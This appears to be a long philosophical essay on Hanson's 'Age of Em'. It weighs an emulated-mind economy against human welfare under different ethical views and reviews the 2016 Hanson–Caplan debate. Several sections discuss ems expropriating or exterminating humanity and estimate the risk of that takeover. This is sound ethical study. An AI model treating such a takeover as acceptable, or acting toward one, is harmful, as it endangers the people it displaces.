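Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry. Caplan responded that the argument still implied that humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era, and asked what was wrong with it. On Caplan's figures, though, the chance of that passes 50 percent only after about 17 months.

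If expropriation means death, humans would have about a 37 percent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of surviving a two-year em era. If survivors live another 1,400 years, existing people can expect about 514 more years on average, far more than the 40 they would have without ems. If survivors live only another 60, the average falls to 22 years, and existing people would be better off without ems. They would also be better off without ems under the fixed case's modest welfare gain, because a 37 percent chance of 96 billion units has an expected value of about 35 billion, less than half of today's total.

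Caplan's inputs are open to question. He assumes the 0.5 percent rather than deriving it. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years and ems run at their typical thousandfold speed, only 40 generations pass in a year. The chance of surviving two years then rises to 67 percent, and the gamble roughly breaks even when the prize is 60 years. He also assumes that every generation poses the same risk. If property rights become more secure the longer they last, as Hanson's argument suggests they might, later generations would be less dangerous than the first. Caplan himself expects employers to select docile ems that pose no serious threat to humanity.

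But these calculations also assume that the danger ends with the em era, which nobody knows. If a 0.5 percent risk per generation continued indefinitely, humans would last 200 generations on average, which is two years at Caplan's pace. To match the 40 years that people already have, the risk would have to be about one in 4,000 per generation, a twentieth of Caplan's figure. Hanson gives good reasons to think that ems would usually respect human property, but those reasons don't come close to showing that the risk would be that low.

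### Objections to taking the gamble

Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. On that reading, his inequality would favour a policy certain to kill 97 percent of people if the remaining 3 percent each gained 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would find such a policy monstrous. Bostrom's simple model shows only that the average would rise, and he says his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. Someone with a person-affecting view can also care about how gains and losses are distributed, or refuse to kill some people to benefit others.

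Distribution matters even more in the em world, where people without savings could starve. In the fixed case, if more than one in six existing people (about 1.3 billion) died and the rest had a welfare of 12, the total would fall below today's 80 billion. That many deaths seems quite possible when so many people own little besides their ability to work. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching superintelligence sooner, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and more to gain. In the em world, the poor could lose everything, so giving them extra weight favours waiting unless someone guarantees them an income first.

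In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's choice of what to count, because most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom suggests that concern for others roughly cancels out, since some grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and some young people would hurry for their grandparents' sake. But that covers only concern for people alive today. Haggstrom also cares about future generations, and thinks ordinary people would consider you crazy if you offered them a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent risk of apocalypse.

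Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a patient who can refuse heart surgery, people could not opt out of a gamble with the whole species. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom suggests that developers should need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection to acting on the inequality, though it doesn't show that people would be wrong to consent. The objection would apply equally to an em economy.

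The figure of 40 years is also a weak point. Bostrom accepts that an independent breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait. If people could get their 1,400 years without ems, through either ordinary medicine or the superintelligence he has in mind, an em economy would give them no extra years, and no risk of death would be worth taking to get one if only length of life mattered. The calculation also leaves out fates worse than death. Because it measures only years of life, surviving for centuries as a captive of the ems would count as a success.

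### Ems who would not otherwise have existed

Counting only existing people creates another problem when humanity can choose what sort of ems to create. Suppose there will be a trillion ems either way. Without regulation, employers copy people who are content with very little, and the ems each have a welfare of 1. With a generous minimum wage, employers copy different people, and the ems each have a welfare of 5. The human retirees each have a welfare of 12 in both cases. Surely the minimum wage is better. But anyone who counts only existing people gets a total of 96 billion in both cases, and the asymmetry doesn't help, because no em has a welfare below zero. An em with a welfare of 1 can't complain that the minimum wage would have been better for it, because with a minimum wage it would never have existed.

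Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates it with environmental policy, where a responsible choice probably wouldn't make any particular future people better off, but would bring a different, better-off group into existence. An earlier version of the entry lists several replies. One can accept that the seemingly wrong choice isn't wrong, argue that an act can wrong people without leaving them worse off, or fault the attitudes of whoever made the choice. An employer who deliberately looks for people who will accept the least seems open to the last criticism.

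Another reply is to adopt a "wide" person-affecting view, on which nobody has a reason to create happy ems, but anyone who is going to create some should create the ones with better lives. This gives the right answer about the minimum wage but has trouble when the choice comes in two steps. Suppose a company declines to create an em with a welfare of 5, which is allowed because it has no duty to create anyone. The next day, it creates a different em with a welfare of 1, which is also allowed. Yet if the company had chosen between the two ems at once, the wide view would have forbidden it to create the second. Forbidding the second step would mean that whether the company may create an em today depends on an em it turned down yesterday. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues that every person-affecting view, narrow or wide, has implausible implications in non-identity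 cases.

Wide views can also give up the protection against being killed and replaced that attracts many people to person-affecting ethics. *Repugnance and replacement* points out that many person-affecting views would in principle endorse killing humans against their will and replacing them with far better-off beings, even if the humans would have had excellent lives. Views that count only existing people, or only those who will exist whatever we choose, don't imply this. The problem doesn't arise in the fixed case, because the ems there are worse off than the humans, but it might with happier ems.

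Neutrality about new happy lives is also hard to state consistently. Suppose that adding a trillion ems to today's world makes it neither better nor worse, whether their welfare is 1 or 5. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", then both enlarged worlds are as good as today's, and so as good as each other. But if the same ems exist in both, the world with welfare 5 is clearly better, because every em is better off and nobody is worse off.

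The usual solution is to say that the enlarged worlds can't be ranked against today's, but this can leave real losses uncounted. If every human's welfare falls from 10 to 9 in the world with ems at 5, that world still has a much higher total than the one with humans at 10 and ems at 1. The same individuals exist in both, so the world with the higher total is better. Since the world with ems at 1 isn't worse than today's, the better world can't be worse than today's either, even though every existing person has lost something. Simply adding up the welfare of existing people avoids this result, but it gives the wrong answer about the minimum wage.

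### An end to humanity that harms nobody

So far, we have treated human deaths in the em world as bad because of what the people who die lose. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an "equivalence" view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. On a "further-loss" view, the absence of humanity afterwards is bad too. Parfit, for example, thought the difference between losing 99 percent of humanity and losing everyone is far greater than the difference between losing nobody and losing 99 percent. In the fixed case, the last 1 percent is 80 million people, who have less than a billion units between them even as rich retirees. Someone who counts only existing people would see their deaths as a small addition to the catastrophe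 of losing the other 99 percent.

Someone who holds an equivalence view can still condemn a violent takeover by ems in the strongest terms. Torres, who holds such a view with some qualifications, argues that people find it hard to grasp how bad 8 billion deaths would be. The last people might also suffer in a way that victims of ordinary disasters don't, because they couldn't console themselves that life would go on elsewhere. The fixed case leaves out this suffering, since it gives everyone who dies a score of 0, however much pain or terror they felt. Whether instant, painless killing is bad is more controversial. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death doesn't harm the person who dies would find nothing bad in it. The fixed case instead treats death as a harm, and counts the lost years as a fall from 10 to 0.

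But the retirees might all live long, comfortable lives, choose to have no children, and leave the world to the ems. The total for existing people would then be 96 billion, the same as if their families continued for a million years, and more than today's 80 billion. Under the strict form of the asymmetry, childlessness is slightly better, because any large future population would include some miserable people whose suffering the happy ones couldn't offset. Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

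Some philosophers accept the result. Torres cites Narveson, who concluded that we have no obligation to keep humanity going, and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who reaches a similar conclusion. She starts from a theory on which an act is wrong only if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that if extinction has no involuntary bad effects on anyone alive, nobody has grounds to reject a principle that permits it.

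A person-affecting view can also take account of what existing people want. Many people hope that their families, languages and traditions will outlast them, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do would lose its point if we knew that humanity was about to end. If that knowledge lowered each retiree's welfare by more than 2 units, the em world would be worse than today even for retirees who always had enough to eat. The drop in welfare might depend on whether they saw the ems as heirs or as strangers. But this reply makes the badness of extinction depend on how the last people feel about it. If they didn't mind, there would be nothing left to object to. Torres, though not a further-loss theorist, admits some sympathy for a further-loss view called humanism.

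## How humanist values judge the loss of human goods and human beings

A humanist can object to a peaceful, childless end of humanity even if the last people don't mind it, because something valuable for its own sake would be lost. Some humanists hold the goods view, which values human goods such as friendship that ems might enjoy too. Others hold the survival view, which values human beings themselves. Hardly anyone has had to choose between the two, because humans are the only creatures we know of who write novels or found orchestras. An em world could still have novels after humans are gone, or humans could survive in it while toil fills everything else.

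### How competition could remove human goods

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways in which a rich and technologically advanced civilisation could lose everything that matters on the goods view. He uses these scenarios, neither of which he predicts, to challenge the assumption that evolution will keep producing good outcomes because it has produced consciousness and culture so far.

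In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", people upload and copy themselves, and engineers learn to isolate parts of one mind and connect them to parts of another. An upload can then rent modules to do arithmetic, to put its thoughts into words, and eventually to examine its goals and run its affairs. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so competition favours them, and uploads who insist on doing their own thinking lose ground. Human-sized minds might turn out to be the most efficient bundles of modules, but Bostrom sees no compelling reason to count on it, since they may suit only the limits of biological brains. The process could end in a society where nobody is conscious, full of structures that are more intricate than anything alive today but have the moral standing of a company or a piece of code.

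Bostrom says this world would be worthless because none of its machines would be conscious or have any welfare, not because silicon had replaced neurons. He sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on brain cells and one that runs on processors.

In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. He lists activities that arguably give human life much of its meaning when people enjoy them for their own sake, including love, sex, friendship, parenting, conversation, humour, games, sport, dancing, art, literature, philosophy, scientific discovery, food and drink. People enjoy these activities because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a more competitive future, the fittest creatures might be those who do nothing but intense, repetitive work, "improving the eighth decimal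 of some economic output measure".

Bostrom doubts that jokes and poems would survive among uploads as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. They might also prove their abilities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them, just as a lender today checks a borrower's bank statements rather than their watch. Some of the displays that did survive might be no better than gang violence, which is also a way of showing off.

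Mindless outsourcing can't happen in the em era as Hanson describes it, because nobody there can take an em's mind apart, though it could happen later. Drudgery is a more immediate danger, since it requires only the selection for workaholics that Hanson already expects. His ems do take breaks, and Slate Star Codex quotes his estimate that mental fatigue lowers a person's performance by about 0.1 percent a minute while rest restores about 1 percent a minute, so roughly a tenth of the working day has to be rest. But an employer who allows breaks for this reason will want whatever restores workers fastest, which may be a nap rather than a conversation.

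Scott Alexander, who wrote that review, describes how a firm could let one em spend every day on holiday, make a thousand copies of it each morning, work the copies for twenty-four hours and then delete them. Every copy would remember a life of constant leisure, yet 99.9 percent of the firm's ems would be working at any moment. Ems who object to deletion couldn't stop this, because firms would copy the ones who don't mind. Alexander warns anyone who would rather not take part that "the economy will leave you behind". He also imagines a copy of Elon Musk who, before asking out a copy of Taylor Swift, looks up how often such invitations succeed (87.35 percent of the time). The couple then take advice from a council of Musks and a council of Swifts. Someone with the goods view has to decide whether this is still love or a well-run substitute, and adding up welfare won't help them decide.

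If all the ems in the fixed case worked under the holiday scheme, about a billion of the trillion would be on holiday on any given day. That is a lot of play in total, but a tiny share of em life. Bostrom notes that creatures who pursue the goods on his list could lose out by dying off, or by keeping their numbers while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards nothing. He considers even the shrinking share a disaster, because the resources could have supported so much more of what matters. That conclusion depends on wanting as much of the goods as possible. Someone who only wants them to continue could be satisfied with the billion ems on holiday, or with 8 billion human retirees.

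Individuals couldn't preserve these goods just by choosing them. People who made time for music would be outcompeted by people who didn't, as would a country that subsidised music by its rivals. Bostrom concludes that if competition does lead to the loss of these goods by default, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could prevent it. A singleton might, for example, tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind we value.

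### The case for keeping human beings

On the survival view, the death of the last human would be a terrible loss even if ems kept every item on Bostrom's list. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of attachment in his essay "The Human Prejudice". According to Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Williams starts from the thought that the universe has no point of view, so there is no cosmic scale of importance on which humans could rank above other creatures. In his view, humans matter more to us, and "It's a human being" is a reason in our moral thinking that needs no further reason to support it.

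Many philosophers would replace that reason with one that sounds less parochial, such as rationality or the capacity to feel. Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because we care about them, then being human counts too, because we also care about that. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, then the argument again relies on the cosmic scale.

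Williams then imagines aliens who are cleverer and better than we are, and who conclude that removing us would improve the universe. He suspects that people who judge only by properties like rationality might end up collaborating with the aliens. Those who resist can appeal to loyalty to their species, which he compares to the loyalty of a group defending its culture against a stronger one. He thought the only question left to ask was "Which side are you on?", as quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

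Ems are less alien than that. They would remember human childhoods, speak human languages and perhaps think of themselves as some of us. They have a claim to our loyalty if it depends on shared memory and culture, but not if it depends on biological kinship. Williams wrote about loyalty to a species, which favours kinship, but his comparison with a threatened culture could support loyalty to ems too.

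In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things of any kind, even when something more valuable could replace them. Someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated the first as a mere container for beauty. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists three grounds for the bias. A thing can matter as the particular thing it is, it can matter to people because of their relationship with it, and we should accept some things as given.

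Cohen complained that a utilitarian sees no difference between adding 5 units of value without destroying anything and adding 10 units by destroying something worth 5. The same complaint can be made about the fixed case, where today's humans account for 80 billion units. A total utilitarian would be just as happy to keep them and add ems worth 920 billion as to lose every human and add ems worth 1,000 billion, because the total is 1,000 billion either way, but Cohen's conservative would see these as very different choices.

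His bias awkwardly protects whatever happens to exist. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that we discover a fake version of Aristotle's lost book on comedy and could exchange it for the original. Surely we should make the exchange, yet the bias favours keeping the fake. Likewise, once ems had replaced humans, the bias would favour keeping the ems over bringing the humans back. Nebel prefers to limit the bias to valuable things that have a good of their own. That would protect every living person, but it would protect humanity as a whole only if things can go well or badly for humanity itself and not just for its members.

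Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, ties the bias to what people value. He argues that some of our strongest reasons for wanting human generations to continue come from attachments we already have, not from a duty to promote the good. As Nebel explains Scheffler's position, valuing something involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with what doesn't exist yet. We might come to value ems, but we can't value them now in the way we value each other.

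Not all of Scheffler's reasons favour human beings over ems, however. Greaves sets out four kinds in a review of the book. Reasons of love come from our love of humanity. Reasons of valuation come from other things that would vanish with us, such as singing, friendship and jokes. Reasons of interest arise because many of our projects lose value if nobody carries them on, and reasons of reciprocity arise from the mutual dependence this creates between generations. Ems who sang and joked would satisfy the reasons of valuation, and they could carry on many of our projects too. Only the reasons of love clearly require humans, and even that depends on what one means by humanity. Wallace argues, in a paper on Scheffler's book, that we love not just a biological species but one that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history. Bioethics Today's *The Importance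 of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* reports that Scheffler considered caregiver robots as successors and didn't think they would suffice. Unlike those robots, though, an em might remember growing up as a human.

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) contrasts two reasons for sustaining humanity. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which Frick defends, is that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes Frick on what makes humanity special: complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history. Ems would have all of these, so Frick's argument supports preserving *Homo sapiens* itself only if the value belongs to humanity as a particular thing with a particular past, and not just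 to its abilities.

Finneron-Burns closes this gap by defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would be over even if the uploads that replaced us were cultured and inventive, lived longer than we do and felt no physical pain. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord define humanity broadly enough to include such uploads, so they could say that it had survived. Finneron-Burns concludes that a future with intelligent life but no humans is no better than extinction. Drawing on Williams, she argues that bodies matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. Her conclusion is harsher than the survival view requires, since someone can mourn humanity and still think it better that beings with culture and humor remain than that none do.

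### What humanists conclude about the fixed case

The fixed case gives each em a welfare of 1 but doesn't specify how it spends its time. The ems could keep the goods on Bostrom's list or do nothing but work.

| Em world | Goods view | Survival view |
|---|---|---|
| Humans retired, ems keep the goods | Good | Good if the human line continues |
| Humans retired, ems only work | Acceptable at best, since only humans enjoy the goods | Good if the human line continues |
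| Humans dead, ems keep the goods | Possibly good | Terrible |
| Humans dead, ems only work | Terrible | Terrible |

The two views disagree most about a future in which the humans are dead but the ems still fall in love and make each other laugh. On the goods view, almost nothing on the list has been lost, though parenting might have been, because an economy that copies trained adults has little need for children. Someone who holds the goods view can approve of this outcome and still regard the killing of 8 billion people as monstrous.

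Humanist values may also count against a future in which humans retire rich. If the retirees have no children, humanity dies out, which is bad on the survival view even though existing people got 96 billion units of welfare. Finneron-Burns imagines people who depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence and can no longer make art or scientific discoveries. She suggests that humanity would then have ended even though humans lived on. Retirees might become like this if their ems wrote all the books and did all the science. Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", which a comfortable income doesn't guarantee.

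### Why larger numbers need not win

A total utilitarian will point out that the humans' 80 billion units are small beside the ems' 1,000 billion. Giving human welfare a fixed extra weight answers this objection only up to a certain number of ems. If a unit of human welfare counts k times as much as a unit of em welfare, today's world is better than the em world without humans when 80k > 1,000, so k has to exceed 12.5. With 10 trillion ems, k would have to exceed 125.

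Cohen's bias could be a weight of this kind, because it isn't absolute. The statue example is most persuasive when the gain is slight, and here the total rises more than twelvefold. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that a consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The human past would then add a lot of value to the total, but enough happy ems could still outweigh it.

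Frick's approach avoids summing value. In a passage that Finneron-Burns discusses, he points out that people can cherish, protect and respect something without wanting more instances of it. Her example is the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can want to preserve without wanting to build other sphinxes. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, because humans die. Keeping a forest going means planting trees, but not as many as possible. If humanity matters in this way, valuing it means securing its survival rather than increasing its numbers, and no number of ems makes up for losing it.

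Someone with the goods view can also reject appeals to large numbers of ems. A trillion ems who are mildly content but never joke or love anyone add a trillion units of welfare but nothing this humanist values, and doubling their number would double only the welfare.

But if only humanity's survival mattered, and not the number of people, killing 99 percent of them would be a minor loss as long as the other 80 million flourished. Hardly anyone believes that, so humanists also have to care about individual people, and about any ems who suffer. They then need a way to weigh these concerns against each other. Williams wouldn't have expected a formula for this. He didn't think it was a failing that we can't care equally about all the suffering in the world, and called it "a condition of our existence and our sanity".

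Greaves suspects that the humanist's reasons rest on utilitarian ones. Scheffler tries to explain why we should worry about future generations, and she replies that this question is not very different from asking why we should love humanity. On the reading of Scheffler she finds most charitable, future people matter, decent people recognise this, and love of humanity is one result. If she is right, happy ems would matter for the same reason, and it would be hard to justify a love that left them out. A humanist can answer that people don't usually love for such reasons. Parents don't love their children because the children raise the world's total welfare, and they wouldn't exchange them for happier ones.

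### The charge of speciesism

Preferring a world of humans to a world of happy ems can look like prejudice. *Science and Speciesism* quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who popularised the word "speciesism" and defined it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Critics of speciesism compare it to racism and sexism.

Williams thought the comparison with racism and sexism misses a difference in how people reason. Racists and sexists who try to justify themselves usually offer a rationalisation, such as a supposed difference in intelligence. People who favour human beings seldom offer a reason, because their attachment is at least as basic as any reason they could give for it. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident, since a racist could also treat race as a basic reason and offer no rationalisation. Grau answers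 that Williams was describing how people actually think, and that a contingent attitude can still be a deep one. That is a fair defence of Williams's description, but it doesn't show that the attitude is good, since the depth of a racist's attitude wouldn't excuse it.

Savulescu also argues that critics of speciesism can appeal to things that human beings value, or to the badness of suffering, without needing a cosmic scale. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* add that people who judge that humans are *not* more important also do so from a human point of view. This seems right. Williams shows that people can be loyal to their species without believing in a cosmic order, but he doesn't show that people who lack this loyalty are confused.

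Ems make the charge harder to answer than animals do. Williams observed that oppressed human groups come of age when they speak for themselves, and that other animals never will. Ems could speak for themselves from the start. A humanist who wanted to deny them fair pay or protection from pain would have to justify it to them, and would probably cite some supposed difference between human and em minds, much as racists have cited supposed differences between races.

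But the survival view doesn't require anyone to discount ems' interests. A person can believe that an em's pain is as bad as a human's and still think the end of humanity would be a terrible loss. Grau makes a similar point about animals, saying that being human can count morally without settling how much it counts, and that a non-human could sometimes deserve equal or higher standing. The charge is strongest when humans and ems need the same land or electricity and the humanist gives it to the humans only because they are human.

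### Whether to disown our descendants

In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson compares people who reject the em world to parents who disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or for taking a job with a cigarette manufacturer. He accepts that a child can betray a parent's deepest values, but says the parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of those values or just an opinion they adopted in support of something deeper. Foragers have often criticised neighbouring farmers, and farmers have criticised industrial life, but we would want both to look closely at their descendants before disowning them. Hanson asks us to do the same for ems by finding out what they enjoy and take pride in, and by listening to how they would criticise us.

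People with the goods view can accept this advice, because they need to know whether ems have friends and make music. They might still find the answer hard to interpret. Wallace points out in a note on transhumanism that biological limits shape nearly all meaningful human activities, from athletics to the arts, and that changing those limits too much might remove the activities' value. Saying goodbye to a dying friend means something different if a copy of the friend made this morning will be at work tomorrow.

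The ems' own accounts of their lives are weaker evidence than Hanson's advice suggests. If employers copy only people who like hard work and don't mind deletion, most ems might approve of the em world, and take sincere pride in it, whatever it had lost. But the success of a way of life doesn't show that it is good. In an example from Bostrom, a plague that killed every mammal would not be good just because it had proved fitter than they were.

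The change that matters most on the survival view also did not happen when foragers gave way to farmers. Farmers were human, and they went on marrying, raising children and burying their dead. Most people alive today, however, would have no em descendants. If humans die out, the ems would be more like the children of one family who inherit a whole town after everyone else has died than like a child whose career shocks its parents. A survival humanist could study the ems closely, admire them and wish them well, and still grieve for the humans who died.

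## The 2016 exchange between Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan

In June 2016 Hanson gave a numerical rating to a future in which humans go extinct. Caplan, a close friend, had just published a harsh critique of *The Age of Em* and wanted to know how much Hanson liked the world it described. Caplan (2016) asked him to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it currently exists, the age of em as Hanson describes it, and the age of em if it ends in human extinction within one calendar year.

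Hanson and Caplan disagreed about more than values, even though both are economists and Caplan granted the technology for the sake of argument. They also disagreed about what ems would be like, and above all about whether ems would feel anything.

### Hanson's ratings

Hanson changed Caplan's first question before answering it. Because Caplan had asked about extinction, Hanson assumed he wanted the total value of the whole future, so he took the question to be about a future in which neither ems nor any other AI ever appears. He used a scale from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best.

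| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they go extinct naturally | 2 |
| Humanity reaches the em stage and has a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

The 2 is therefore not a judgment of life in 2016. Reaching the em stage raises the rating by 3 points and human extinction lowers it by 0.1, so the gain is 30 times the loss. Even an em era certain to kill every human would rate 2.9 points higher than a future without AI.

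Hanson thought extinction was a real possibility. They debated at the Soho Forum that October, and Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson gave a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent. A 30 percent risk would lower a rating of 5 only to 4.97, but someone who counts only existing people would reject it in the fixed case, where the highest acceptable risk is one in six.

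Caplan replied that he didn't expect robots to wipe out mankind, but that if they did, it would be "the worst thing that ever happened", and even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. Hanson answered that he was not at all indifferent, since if the total value of the future is huge, a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm.

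The arithmetic in Hanson's reply is sound, and the reply doesn't contradict Caplan's description. A loss of 0.1 could be larger than all past disasters combined and still be small beside the rest of the future. A person can also be horrified by 8 billion deaths and still think that something else outweighs them. Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether anything ems gain could make up for the loss.

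For a total utilitarian, 0.1 is surprisingly large. If it stands for the 96 billion units that the retirees have in the fixed case, the 3 points for reaching the em stage are worth 2,880 billion units, less than three times the welfare of the trillion ems. But on Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ possible lives per century, the deaths of 8 billion people would be far too small to affect the first decimal place. Hanson may have included the descendants those people would have had, valued biological humans for more than their numbers, or just picked a small figure.

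### The em world that Caplan hoped for

Caplan thought the em world would be wonderful for humans if it worked as Hanson describes. In his original critique on Econlib, he objected to Hanson's claim that humans would be "marginalized". He argued that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90 percent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. Humans, he wrote, would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". He later compared them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling cars. Hanson explained that he had borrowed the gloomy language from his audiences, who complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans might own most of the em economy for a while.

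Caplan even hoped that the age of em would come, though he thought it "astronomically unlikely". But he hoped for a different version from Hanson's. He expected employers to copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life. In *Hanson's Predictions*, a test of five pages from the book, he wrote that humans would own all the ems and ems would own nothing. He believed that ems this docile would leave humans in control.

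But if ems were as human as Hanson supposes, Caplan expected them to turn on biological humans within a year or two, as his calculation of the risk per generation implied. He thought the danger would probably grow with time, because ems would soon develop a separate identity and would vastly outnumber the humans, who would be rich but contribute nothing to the economy. He saw no contradiction between his praise and his warning, because he thought people alive today would be pleased to live in the em world Hanson describes but horrified by what Hanson's assumptions would lead to.

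### How much of the scenario they shared

Hanson wanted critics to judge his forecasts and leave aside how much they valued the result. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked Caplan where Hanson would rank among tenured social science professors given the same forecasting task. Caplan (2016) put him around the 20th percentile for accuracy and at or above the 99th for the number of forecasts. Caplan said that everything depended on which people get emulated, and that if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong.

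Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan did so and lowered his estimate of how much was wrong to 80 percent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through the same comments and found 19 clear judgments, 12 of them (63 percent) disagreements. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. Hanson calculated that without those six, Caplan would have found him only 31 percent wrong. Caplan agreed that humans without savings or support would probably starve.

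Hanson and Caplan based their expectations about docility on different reasons. Caplan (2016) argued that employers could make a few dozen copies of a worker, use threats to discover the most it could do, and then punish any other copy that did less. He doubted that sympathy would stop them. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan predicted that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters.

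Hanson found little support for this in research on what makes workers productive, and said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. He also pointed out in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would therefore either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will. This is a good reason to doubt that the first ems would be slaves, but a weaker one for later copies, which employers could make without scanning anyone again.

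Hanson expected the em economy to double every month, while Caplan expected at most a few extra percentage points of growth a year. With growth that slow, a trillion ems would not appear within a few years, and the retirees would get rich much more gradually. So the two men were judging quite different societies that they imagined arising from the same technology, rather than putting different values on one future.

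### What Caplan has said about machine consciousness

Caplan's doubts about conscious software are much older than Hanson's book. In 1992, he wrote a paper for a course taught by the philosopher John Searle, which he republished after Searle's death as *Solving the Mind-Body Problem*. He argued that the mind and the brain are separate things, that the brain causes the mind, and that the mind cannot exist without the brain. He called this view "entity-dualism".

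Caplan applied similar ideas to emulations in 2009, when he and Hanson argued about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. In *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*, Caplan said that an upload of Hanson would be a mere simulation, not Hanson. Hanson replied in *Philosophy Kills* that a mind consists of the signals its parts send each other, so new parts that sent the same signals would feel just as the old ones did. Caplan answered that if we learn anything from neurology here, it is that thoughts and feelings require a biological brain. He also said that they ultimately disagreed about priors, the beliefs each of them held before looking at the evidence.

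In June 2016 Caplan asked why "mere simulations" would be conscious. The next month he said he thought ems wouldn't really be conscious. On that assumption, he called a world of enslaved ems a great outcome, since humans would be rich and safe and the ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. In his fullest statement, on 1 August, Caplan (2016) promised an argument strongly suggesting that AIs are no more conscious than a choose-your-own-adventure book, but he added, "Maybe I'm wrong."

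Caplan sounded more certain in a later essay, *AI, Muybridge, and the Mind*. He denied that AIs are even slightly conscious, and compared people who think otherwise to early viewers of photographs who wondered whether the people in the pictures could see them. But he was writing mainly about software trained to talk like humans, which is different from a working copy of a brain.

In *Beware Concept Intuitions*, Hanson attributed an even stronger position to Caplan, writing that Caplan thinks he knows conscious machines are impossible simply because "mind" and "matter" seem to be categories that cannot overlap. Caplan's appeals to common sense give this reading some support. But he wrote in the 1992 paper that we learn from experience that minds need brains, and in 2016 he allowed that he might be mistaken. The fairest reading is that he firmly believes ems would not be conscious, but has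 not shown or consistently claimed that they couldn't be.

### Whether ems count for nothing or never count for enough

Hanson also joked that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who think that nothing is conscious or has moral value unless it contains many atoms with eight protons (oxygen). This conflates the claim that ems have no experiences with the claim that they do, but that no number of ems could make up for the loss of humanity. The two claims lead to different arguments. Caplan clearly held the first. Whether he held the second is harder to tell, because his verdict on extinction follows from nearly every combination of beliefs and values in the fixed case.

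| Values | Today | Humans dead, ems conscious | Humans dead, ems not conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 80 billion | 1,000 billion | 0 |
| Person-affecting, existing people only | 80 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Humanist, survival view | Humanity continues | Terrible | Terrible |

Only a total utilitarian who thinks ems are conscious prefers either outcome in the last two columns to today. If ems feel nothing, a total utilitarian agrees with Caplan, because even an infinite number of lives without welfare has a total welfare of zero.

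Several of Caplan's remarks suggest this was his reason. On 13 June, he wrote that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans made sense if ems were literally conscious but not otherwise. In August, he said the whole evaluation depends on consciousness. He warned that if AIs only simulate feelings, preferring trillions of them to humanity could be the greatest moral mistake ever made. His remark about the paper shredder also suggests he would care about ems' pain if he thought it was real.

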